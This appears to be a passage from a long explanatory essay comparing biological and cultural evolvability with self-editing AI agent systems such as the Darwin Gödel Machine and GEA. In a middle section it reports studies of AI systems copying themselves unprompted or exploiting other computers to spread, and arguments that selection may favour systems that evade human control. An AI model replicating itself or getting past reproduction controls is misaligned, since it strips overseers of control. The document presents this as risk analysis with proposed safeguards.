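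Researchers measure evolvability in different ways. *Innovation in viruses* simulated viruses on a computer, generated ten million offspring from each genome, and multiplied the fraction that were fitter than the parent by their average improvement. If 20,000 of the ten million were fitter, by 3% on average, the result would be 0.002 × 0.03 = 0.00006. This measure covers only one step. *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (Woods, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) allows for many steps by defining evolvability as the expected rise in a lineage's fitness after it has evolved from a given genotype for a set time in a set environment. This definition closely resembles improvement@k, which gives an improver a starting agent and a fixed number of attempts.

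### Bacteria that fell behind and won

Woods and colleagues studied bacteria from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, in which twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* adapt to a scarce food supply. The laboratory periodically freezes samples, so researchers can revive bacteria from an early stage and let them evolve again.

By generation 500, one population contained several competing lineages. One lineage had mutations in the gene *topA* and the *rbs* genes, and its descendants later took over the population. Woods and colleagues revived two bacteria from this lineage (the eventual winners) and two from lineages that died out (the eventual losers), then grew them together to compare their fitness, meaning how fast they multiply. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have gone extinct within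 about 350 generations.

The winners might have been lucky and gained a very good mutation just in time. Woods and colleagues replayed the contest to find out.

1. They started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria, 40 in all.
2. Each population evolved separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had coexisted the first time.
3. The researchers took one bacterium from each population and grew winners' descendants against losers' descendants in pairs.

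The winners' descendants were now about 2.1% fitter on average. This advantage reappeared across separate runs, so luck in the original population can't explain it.

The winners needed several mutations to catch up with the losers. The first useful mutation to spread was worth 1.8 percentage points more in the winners than in the losers, which still left the winners about 4.5% behind. The winners did not mutate faster. Four of their sequenced descendants had gained 16 mutations in total, and four descendants of the losers had gained 15.

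Much of the explanation lies in another gene, *spoT*, which regulates many others. Six of the 20 populations descended from winners produced a *spoT* mutation, and none of the 20 descended from losers did, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Woods and colleagues then inserted one such mutation into a winner and a loser. It greatly increased the winner's fitness but had no significant effect on the loser's. The losers had a different *topA* mutation, right next to the site of the winners' mutation, that cancelled most or all of the benefit of changing *spoT*.

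The *spoT* mutation helped the winners about as much as it helped their ancestor, so the winners had not become better at adapting through this gene. Instead, the losers had gained an early advantage that prevented a later one. Only six of the 20 winning populations had *spoT* mutations, so other interactions between genes probably contributed too.

A coding agent can make the same mistake by adopting tools that raise its score but make its code hard to edit. Clade metaproductivity measures the prospects of an agent's lineage, so selecting for it would favour the eventual winners. The replay by Woods and colleagues measures such prospects better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, because it gave each starting point ten fresh runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates them from a single search, in which one lucky edit can affect a whole branch.

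The replay doesn't isolate the source of variation from the rest of the organism the way a swap test would. Other experiments come closer. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* cites laboratory work in which researchers engineered *E. coli* to exchange genes constantly and mutate more often. These bacteria adapted faster than the controls. Because people made that change, the result doesn't show that selection would have favoured it.

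### Selecting lineages that mutate usefully

Selection acts only weakly on evolvability. Andreas Wagner (2022) explains that a mutation that changes evolvability need not affect its carrier's fitness. It can spread through the benefits of later mutations, but these are rare, often fewer than one per genome per replication. Biologists call this indirect process second-order selection. Woods and colleagues expect it to matter in large asexual populations, where rival lineages each accumulate several beneficial mutations before any of them takes over.

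Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made the selection much stronger by letting whole lineages live or die by their capacity to change. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can grow in a form that produces cellulose (CEL+) or a form that doesn't (CEL−). According to ESPCI Paris' *When Evolution Learns to Evolve*, each cycle had these stages:

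1. A lineage began with a single CEL+ genotype.
2. It had to produce a CEL− mutant, from which the next stage started.
3. It then had to produce a CEL+ mutant to complete the cycle.
4. A lineage that failed either change went extinct, and lineages that succeeded could spread in its place.

A lineage could not survive by growing quickly in one form. It had to keep generating the right mutant, cycle after cycle.

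*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes one lineage that evolved a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene. The cell's copying machinery tends to slip on repeated DNA and add or drop a repeat. One slip can disable the gene and another can restore it, so the sequence works as a switch. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* reports that the switch arose in several steps and that its site mutated up to 10,000 times as often as in the original lineage. The researchers analysed more than 500 mutations. Some disease-causing bacteria have similar switches.

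The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, presents the result as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. The researchers' more careful statement in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025) correctly describes mechanisms that only seem to give foresight and that arise without breaking any principle of evolution. The bacteria could switch between two forms because their ancestors had needed to do so many times. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have done better with a third form they had never needed.

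The experiment includes a process that selects lineages for long-run success, which Watson and colleagues found missing. It shows that such a process can produce better-aimed mutation, but the researchers built the process themselves, so the experiment does not show how often one occurs in nature. The outcome is also hard to predict. In simulations of changing environments, *The variability of evolvability* found that whether and how evolvability evolved varied with the fitness conditions, even under the same kind of selection.

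Barnett's *Evolving evolvability via lineage selection* compares evolution to a game in which the aim is to keep playing. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it focuses on what an individual's lineage can become rather than how the individual performs now. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search is meant to end with one excellent agent, while Barnett's lineages only had to survive. The original Darwin Gödel Machine puts less selection pressure on lineages than either, because it never removes one for failing to improve.

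Researchers could borrow the bacterial design by alternating between two kinds of task, such as paper review and robotics. After each change of task, every lineage of agents would have a fixed number of edits to reach a passing score, and the researchers would remove those that failed from the archive. If the survivors needed fewer and fewer edits, a third kind of task could show whether the agents had become better at adapting or had only built a way to change between the first two tasks.

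Experiments therefore support the premise that both processes can change how their own variation arises. The best evidence is the *Hyperagents* transfer test for machines and the evolved switch for bacteria. The sizes of these two changes can't be compared, because one result is a gain in accuracy and the other is a ratio of mutation rates.

### The search for a common scale

Biologists do have a unit for the speed of evolution. J. B. S. Haldane proposed it in 1949 and called it the darwin. A trait evolves at one darwin if it changes by a factor of e, about 2.718, in a million years:

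rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / t

Here x₁ and x₂ are the trait's average values at the start and end, and t is the time between them in millions of years. If a species' teeth lengthen from 10 to 11 millimetres over 100,000 years, the rate is ln(1.1)/0.1 ≈ 0.95 darwins. The logarithm lets us compare large and small animals, since a 10% increase counts the same for a mouse as for an elephant.

The measured rate depends heavily on the time between measurements. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared about 500 published rates. The averages ran from tens of thousands of darwins, in selection experiments lasting a few years, to less than a tenth of a darwin, in fossils spanning millions of years. The fossil species did not necessarily change so much more slowly from year to year, because traits often rise and fall, and most of that movement cancels out over a long interval. If a bird's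 beak is 5% deeper after a wet year than after a dry one, the rate over that one year is 0.049/0.000001, or about 49,000 darwins. If beaks are also 5% deeper than at the start after a million years, the rate over that interval is 0.049 darwins.

For an AI agent there is a further difficulty, the choice of trait. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot search solved 30.7% of the full benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original. In successes, the change is

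ln(30.7/14.2) ≈ 0.77

But the same agent went from failing 85.8% of the tasks to failing 69.3%, and in failures the size of the change is

ln(85.8/69.3) ≈ 0.21

Both figures describe the same agent on the same test, but the first is 3.6 times the second. Neither trait is the correct one, and the choice of trait can reverse the ranking of two systems, as a comparison with a hypothetical second system shows.

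| Change in tasks solved | Log change in successes | Log change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2% to 30.7% | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The first system changed about 14 times as much as the second when measured by successes, but less than a third as much when measured by failures. Tooth length doesn't have this problem, because it has no ceiling at 100% and no natural opposite that biologists could measure instead.

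The formula can still be applied, but the results mean little. If the Polyglot search took two weeks, as one of the SWE-bench searches did, the agent evolved at about 20 million darwins measured by successes, or 5.6 million measured by failures. The bacteria that Woods and colleagues revived were 13% to 23% fitter than their ancestor after 500 generations, which take about 75 days in that experiment. Their fitness therefore evolved at 0.6 to 1 million darwins. The agent was 6 to 34 times as fast as the bacteria, depending on which figures are used. It would be tens or hundreds of millions of times as fast as Gingerich's fossil averages, but the bacteria were millions of times as fast as those averages too. Most of the gap with the fossils comes from comparing weeks with millions of years.

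Another unit, the haldane, measures change in standard deviations per generation. It doesn't depend on calendar time, but it requires a population with a meaningful spread and a clearly defined generation. The agents in an archive range from broken ones to the current best, so their spread depends on which failures the system keeps. The system's 80 rounds also don't correspond to 80 generations, because each round can start from any agent in the archive, and the best agent's line of descent may be much shorter.

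Comparing how far AI systems and organisms change works no better than comparing how fast they change. The eight bacteria that Woods and colleagues sequenced had gained two to five mutations each in 883 generations, while an agent can rewrite hundreds of lines in one edit. But there is no way to convert letters of DNA into lines of Python, and a comparison of behaviour depends on the tasks, which a bacterium and a coding agent don't share.

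A narrower comparison could work, using the share of offspring that do better than their parent. The measure from the virus simulation starts with this share, which has no unit. Researchers could take one agent's code, produce some children by random mutation and others by a language model's edits, and count the improvements in each group. If 5 of 10,000 random edits helped and 20 of 200 model-written edits did, the model's edits would be 200 times as likely to help. This ratio would measure the foresight that separates machine edits from mutation, and researchers wouldn't have to decide what an agent and a bacterium have in common. The comparison would need many more test tasks than usual, because on a short benchmark many harmless but useless edits would seem to help by chance.

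### Evolvable AI and its two settings

Some uses of the comparison don't need a common scale. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn in *Evolvable AI* of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their argument depends on what selection favours, not on a rate of change measured in darwins.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings. In a breeder setting, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, people decide what counts as fit and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem setting, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever copies itself most successfully becomes common, whether or not anyone wants it. They draw on decades of experiments with self-copying programs, in which selfish replication reliably led to cheating and parasitism, even among very simple ones.

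Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also doubt that AI developers can stay in control as animal breeders have. They argue that people bred animals mostly for traits such as more milk or wool, which did not affect human control over the animals' reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system evade control. Any imperfect barrier to reproduction also favours the variants that get past it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

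According to the same account, AI could outpace biological evolution because it can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design instead of waiting for random mutations. Those features also make the process less like the one that produced the parasites, so the comparison behind the warning is less direct. The warning could still hold if selfishness comes from selection rather than from the source of variation, because even well-aimed edits in an open environment would leave more copies of whatever spreads best. The lesson from self-copying programs is much weaker in a breeder setting, where a variant leaves descendants only if it scores well on somebody's test.

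Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage of present AI development, so the process is domestication. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which limits their ability to catch rare catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports them, because if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a thousand tests will miss the fault 99% of the time, and a million uses will then produce about ten disasters. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes some risk but points out that dog breeders also selected on behaviour and looks, knowing nothing about genetics. That is a fair defence of breeding in general, but an AI system, unlike a dog, can run on a million computers at once with the same hidden fault in every copy.

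They also disagree about how close the ecosystem setting is. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves onto them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't yet a product of evolution. Copying provides inheritance, but evolution also requires that the copies vary and that some variants spread more than others. Boudry thinks that evolution in the wild could produce systems with drives of their own after millions of rounds of selection. That number fits blind mutation better than edits by a capable model, so it is less reassuring than it seems. The two sides are closer on policy than the exchange suggests, since Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

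### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a published response to the original paper, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings but argue that regulators can't enforce it until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances of itself without a person
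- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or trained add-ons persist from one version to the next
- how it produces variation, for example by rewriting or merging models
- what selects among the variants, such as rewards, benchmarks, market performance or success at evading controls
- what it can reach, including web browsers, cloud computers, robots and an organisation's own procedures

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but people start each run and the outer program controls the copying. These properties place it in the breeder setting. It would leave that setting if it could start copies of itself on computers that its operators don't control.

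Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and model merges, and to release a system only if it meets explicit conditions. It must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, its variants must carry signatures that the developer can revoke, and it must pass shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance. These conditions are clear enough to audit, but most are pass-or-fail rules and don't provide the measure of evolvability that Rana and Singh ask for.

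The experiments on evolvability suggest four properties that testers could measure. They could measure replication by counting how many further working copies each unsupervised copy makes in a sealed network, since a lineage can grow only if the average exceeds one. To measure inheritance, they could plant a harmless change and count the generations it survives. They could measure variation by the share of altered copies that still work, and selection by whether some of those variants reliably leave more copies than others. A system that scored near zero on any one of these could not sustain open-ended evolution under the test conditions, however capable it was. If a system scored higher on all four, regulators could use the scores to set a limit, although a sealed network may lack opportunities that an escaped system would find outside it.

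## The comparison with cultural evolution

People pass on what they have learned as well as their genes. This makes human culture seem closer to AI self-redesign than biological evolution is, since people and self-editing agents both make changes in response to problems they have met. *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an excerpt from Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, ranks organisms, people and future machines by how much of themselves they can design.

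### Tegmark's software and hardware

Tegmark classes bacteria as Life 1.0 because evolution produces both their bodies and their behaviour. A bacterium's DNA, for example, fixes its rule for swimming toward sugar. People are Life 2.0. Evolution produces their bodies, which Tegmark calls hardware, but they design much of their software, meaning the knowledge and algorithms they use to process what they sense and decide what to do. A girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy, for example, changes her behaviour at once. Life 3.0 would design both its hardware and its software. Tegmark recognises that the boundaries are fuzzy, and suggests that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1.

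His idea of designing software is broader than self-redesign as defined here. Learning French changes a brain much as training changes a model's weights, but it doesn't change how the brain learns. By the narrower definition, people redesign their software only when they change how they learn or think.

Current AI agents don't fit the scale neatly. They can rewrite their scaffolds, but they fall short of Life 3.0 because none designs its own chips. Most also fall short of Life 2.0 in one respect, because their frozen models, unlike human brains, can't retain what they learn.

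### What reading changes in the brain

Reading is a good test of Tegmark's distinction because it is a recent invention. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, point out that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years, so the brain's reading circuits can't have evolved for reading. Yet all literate adults have a small region of the left visual cortex that responds to written words. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this by "neuronal recycling", in which learning to read repurposes circuits that originally did other visual work.

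*The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) reports repeated brain scans of ten six-year-olds before and during their first year of school. As the children learned to read, spots in the expected region began responding to words. These spots had earlier responded weakly to pictures of tools, and they kept that response while gaining a stronger one to words. Responses to faces and other images stayed largely stable. The researchers therefore revised the theory to propose that reading moves into cortex that is not yet strongly specialised and leaves established responses in place.

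That study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come with age. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of teaching over two weeks, in either letters or spoken language. Responses in the word region changed differently in the two groups, which is causal evidence that teaching alters the visual cortex. But the difference came mainly from a weaker response to words in the spoken-language group. The rise in the letter group was not statistically significant, and the region didn't yet respond more strongly to words than to other images.

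There is also evidence of change in the brain's wiring. *Reading and White Matter Development*, a review of 89 studies, links reading to changes in the fibres that connect regions of the left hemisphere. The number of neurons may not change, however. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a study that found no difference in the number of neurons in one part of the temporal lobe between men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight.

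Learning physically alters the brain, so the brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Tegmark could reply that he counts changes in the connections between neurons as software, since those connections store what people know. His distinction would then separate what people learn from what their genes specify, which is still useful. Nothing in these studies suggests that reading replaces the brain's basic rules for learning.

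The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture supplies some of the mechanisms of thought as well as its content. Reading is her clearest case. More controversially, she claims that children also develop imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds largely through dealing with other people, starting from general learning abilities that their genes provide. Many psychologists think genes specify more than that. Newborns being able to imitate would count against her, but studies of whether they can have had conflicting results.

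If Heyes is right that children learn to imitate from other people, culture has changed the mechanism by which humans improve themselves, because children then use imitation to learn much else. The closest AI parallel is SEAL, a language model that writes its own training data, because the weights it trains also store its method of improving itself.

### Cumulative culture and guided variation

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson describe human culture as cumulative, meaning that changes build up over generations until people can do things nobody could have invented alone. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) quotes their example of the !Kung San, who need to know how to find water, track game and make arrow poison to live in the Kalahari. The Inuit have the same kind of brain but rely on different inherited knowledge to live on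 the Arctic tundra.

Boyd and Richerson call one source of such change **guided variation**. A person copies a practice, improves it through experience, and passes on the improved version. In a simple form of their model, the average value of a trait moves from x to x′ in one generation:

x′ = x + a(H − x)

H is the value that learners come to prefer, and a, between 0 and 1, is the strength of learning. Suppose hunters inherit arrows 60 centimetres long, their trials lead them to prefer 80 centimetres, and a is 0.25. The average length rises to 65 centimetres in the next generation and to 68.75 in the one after.

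Unlike selection, guided variation works even if everyone starts with the same arrow. It also moves the population toward H whether or not H is a good choice. If the hunters' trials are misleading and 70 centimetres is best, the average length will still rise past 70.

The Darwin Gödel Machine combines guided variation with selection. Its archive begins with a single agent, so its first change must come from an edit made in response to a failure. The rule for choosing parents then determines which agents get more descendants. A benchmark with faulty tests is the counterpart of the misleading trials, since it can steer every edit toward the wrong design.

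### Do self-editing agents have a cumulative culture?

Mesoudi and Thornton identify four core criteria for cumulative cultural evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive clearly meets the first, but whether it meets the other three depends on how strictly one reads them.

1. **Behaviour changes.** The agents meet this criterion whenever an edit alters how they work.
2. **Others acquire the change by social learning.** This is doubtful. A child agent starts as a copy of its parent's code, which is more like inheriting a genome than learning from a neighbour, and Mesoudi and Thornton exclude improvements that spread genetically.
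3. **The change improves performance.** The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. But Mesoudi and Thornton define performance by what the individuals themselves want or value, whereas people chose the agents' benchmark.
4. **The first three steps repeat and bring further improvement.** Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but the tradition never develops. The best agent in the archive contains several improvements from successive generations, so it passes if inheriting code counts as social learning.

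These criteria are not demanding, because homing pigeons meet all four. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, a pigeon learned a route home and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. The researchers kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. After five such generations, the routes were shorter than those of single birds or fixed pairs that had flown equally often.

Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that human success depends on five further features, which nobody had found in other species by 2018. The archive has the first two. An edit can depend on a tool that an ancestor added, as calculus depends on arithmetic, and the archive splits into separate lineages. It lacks the third, recombination, because each child has only one parent.

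The fourth is finding a new use for an old trait, as when shipbuilders used the iron hinges of cathedral doors for rudders. The improvers in the *Hyperagents* experiments did something similar when they applied methods from paper review and robotics to marking mathematics, although researchers moved them to the new task.

The last feature is that culture creates new standards of success. Cars created a need for better tyres, and manufacturers then explored designs that would have had no purpose before. None of the five self-modifying systems compared earlier can set itself a new kind of test, so this is the largest difference between them and human culture.

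*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* draws a related distinction between making better use of known natural phenomena and exploiting new ones. It attributes the diversity and complexity of human culture to exploiting new phenomena. An agent that keeps refining its scaffold around a frozen model is closer to making better use of known ones.

Boyd and Richerson's idea that culture goes beyond individual invention suggests another test. Researchers could give many copies of the original agent the archive's whole budget, with no inherited edits, and ask each to write the best agent it can in one attempt. If none came close to the archive's best agent, accumulation would have produced something the original agent couldn't invent alone. This test is hard to run on people, because they have already learned so much before any experiment begins, but researchers can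 restart an agent from the same state as often as they like.

### Agents that share experience

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) added the social learning and recombination that the Darwin Gödel Machine lacks. They argue that an archive of separate branches wastes discoveries, because a useful tool on one branch can't reach an agent on another. Organisms mostly face this limit too, but programs can avoid it by reading each other's code. Their system, GEA, evolves agents in groups of two.

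1. **Choose two parents.** Each agent's score is α × √n, where α is its success rate and n is its novelty. The two highest scorers become parents.
2. **Pool their experience.** Each parent contributes the past edits to its code, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt, and the test result.
3. **Edit both agents.** For each parent, OpenAI's o1 reads the whole pool and suggests changes. A Claude model then makes them in that agent's code.
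4. **Test and store the children.** Both go into the archive if they run and can still do basic coding.

Novelty is an agent's average distance from the four agents most similar to it, based on which tasks each solves. If two agents each solve 30 tasks and have 24 of them in common, the distance between them is 1 − 24/√(30 × 30) = 0.2. An agent with a success rate of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.60 × √0.09 = 0.18. An agent with a lower success rate of 0.50 but a higher novelty of 0.16 scores 0.50 × √0.16 = 0.20, so it ranks higher.

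Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each system produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot. Both used the same sequence of Claude models and had similar costs, about $13,000 per SWE-bench run. The table gives the best agent's score in percent.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| GEA | 71.0 | 88.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, new version | 56.7 | 68.3 |
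| Leading human-designed agent | 71.8 | 52.0 |

The comparison with human designs is weak because the human-designed agents ran on GPT-5, while GEA finished its runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of GEA's 36-point lead on Polyglot may come from this difference in models.

The two evolving systems used the same models, but their SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. The lower score, 56.7%, matches 34 successes out of 60, the number of tasks in the first two stages of testing, but no whole number of successes on the full benchmark of 500 tasks would give that score. GEA's 71.0% matches 355 successes out of 500 and can't come from 60 tasks. If the lower score comes from only 60 tasks, its standard error would be about 6.4 points, so GEA's true lead could be much smaller or larger than 14 points.

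The systems also choose parents differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of sharing. Researchers could isolate it with a control that chooses parents by GEA's rule but shows each agent only its own records.

The code is more direct evidence that discoveries spread. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool changes that drove the improvements. GEA's best agent had eight of them. The other system's best agent had five, and the missing four remained on separate branches. GEA's best agent also drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the other system's best agent. Part of that difference comes from the design, because an agent that learns from two parents collects ancestors faster than an agent with one.

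In another test, Weng and colleagues put bugs into an agent's code by hand. GEA repaired them in an average of 1.4 rounds over five trials, compared with five for the Darwin Gödel Machine. GEA had paired the faulty agent with a working one from the same parent group, so the repair may have been mostly copying. Copying would still be evidence of social learning, but the result doesn't show that the agents are better at diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

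### The pace of cultural change

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) tested the common assumption that culture evolves faster than organisms do. He collected 573 rates of change from archaeology, for traits such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses, and compared them with 503 rates for animals, all in darwins. Measured rates are lower over longer intervals in both sets, so he fitted a line to each and compared the two at equal intervals.

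| Interval | Animals | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,000 darwins (1% change) | 76,000 darwins (1% change) |
| A year | 14,700 darwins (1% change) | 22,000 darwins (2% change) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6% change) | 349 darwins (42% change) |

Technologies changed 1.5 times as fast as animals over a year and almost six times as fast over a thousand years. The gap widens because technological change accumulates more steadily. On Perreault's fitted lines, the logarithmic change over an interval ten times as long is about 2.5 times as large for technologies and 1.6 times as large for animals.

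Perreault cautions that his results may not extend to social norms or political institutions. He also thinks the archaeological record underestimates fast change, because a sudden shift in tools can look like the arrival of a different people. Averages also hide short bursts of change. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes long periods in which prehistoric tools changed little, separated by brief "cultural explosions". The chart also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, since a thicker pot isn't necessarily a better one.

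Adding machines to the chart would take several kinds of data that nobody has yet assembled:

- **A size without a ceiling**, such as the length of a scaffold or the number of its tools. Percentages on a benchmark give contradictory rates.
- **Averages for whole populations of agents**, since the best agent alone would exaggerate the change.
- **The same lineages at many intervals**, from hours to years. Most experiments with self-editing agents last days or weeks.
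- **Agents in ordinary use.** Perreault excluded animals in laboratories and in habitats that people had disturbed, but almost all records of self-editing agents come from experiments.
- **A rule for replacements.** When a company swaps in a newly trained base model, researchers have to decide whether the old lineage has changed or ended.

Even with those data, the result would need careful interpretation. If a scaffold doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 lines in two weeks, its rate of change would be about 18 million darwins, over a hundred times the rate that Perreault's line gives for technologies over the same interval. Much of that difference would reflect how easy it is to add text to a file.

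### Why machine redesign is hard to separate from human culture

Language models learn from human writing, so their redesigns draw on human culture from the start. ASI-ARCH, the system that designs linear-attention networks, took about half of its ideas from a library of published research, according to its own analysis. When an agent adds a tool for searching code, it may be reproducing a practice that programmers worked out decades ago. Researchers could test how much agents add by training a model only on text from before some technique existed, then checking whether its agents rediscover the technique. Having much less training data would also make the model weaker, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

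Sharing makes descent hard to trace. Patents are a rare record of where ideas came from, because inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on. Mesoudi and Thornton report that the proportion of patents combining earlier ones has grown since 1870. A log can record which edits an agent read, but not which of them influenced its next edit. Two agents may also write the same tool independently because they run on the same model. Mixing also complicates clade metaproductivity, which scores an agent by its descendants. If an agent learned from two lineages, its successes would count for both.

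Culture has no fixed measure of improvement, either. Mesoudi and Thornton ask whether knowing quantum physics helps people have more surviving children, and suggest that wealth or status may be a better measure of success in modern societies. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* examines whether "improved performance" makes sense for music at all. A benchmark avoids this problem by defining improvement in advance, so agents meet the improvement criterion partly because their designers made it easy to check.

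Finally, people and institutions decide much of what survives. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that innovators put in the effort to produce new knowledge that others can easily copy, and that patents or patronage may be needed to keep innovation going. GEA avoids this problem because its outer program makes every parent share. Companies don't have to share, and Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's published assessment partly because it might help other developers. A useful redesign at one company may therefore spread slowly, however quickly its agents could copy it.

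### Machines inside human culture

*Machine culture*, a 2023 article by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, argues against treating the two processes as separate, because machines already take part in all three elements of cultural evolution. They produce variation, such as new strategies in the game of Go. They transmit culture when people learn from chatbots, and they affect selection when recommendation programs determine which songs, videos and opinions people see.

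This describes culture today well, but taking part in culture is different from redesigning oneself. A recommendation program can change a nation's taste in music while its own code stays the same. Cultural influence and redesign become connected when machine-written text and code enter the training data of later models. An idea might then pass from a model to a programmer and on to another model, and researchers would find it as hard to divide credit between people and AI as laboratories do in their own work.

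Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, goes further and argues that people and AI could become a single evolving unit. Something similar happened when two kinds of free-living microbe merged to form the ancestor of plant and animal cells. Natural selection can act on partnerships if they differ from one another, leave offspring that resemble them, and vary in success because of their differences.

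Rainey describes an experiment in which an outside rule imposed these conditions on bacteria. Each of 60 small communities contained a red strain and a faster-growing green strain. Every two days, researchers kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mix and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the selected communities were still mixed, but green had taken over where researchers had picked survivors at random.

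For people and AI, the rule could be a law or custom that gives each child a device with the algorithms that a parent's use had shaped. If those algorithms affected how many children people had, selection would act on the person and the device together. Rainey expects the partners to become more dependent on each other until the rule is no longer necessary. He accepts that a hammer also affects its owner's prospects, but replies that AI can learn from its owner and respond. He also worries that governments or religious groups could tamper with what parents pass on.

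The bacteria show that selection can hold two partners together, but they aren't evidence about people and their devices. Rainey's proposal requires differences between devices to last from one human generation to the next. A company that sends the same update to every device would erase many of these differences, and an assistant's software might change dozens of times before a child grew up. The inherited part would be more likely to last if it were something that updates don't change, such as an assistant's stored memories of a family.
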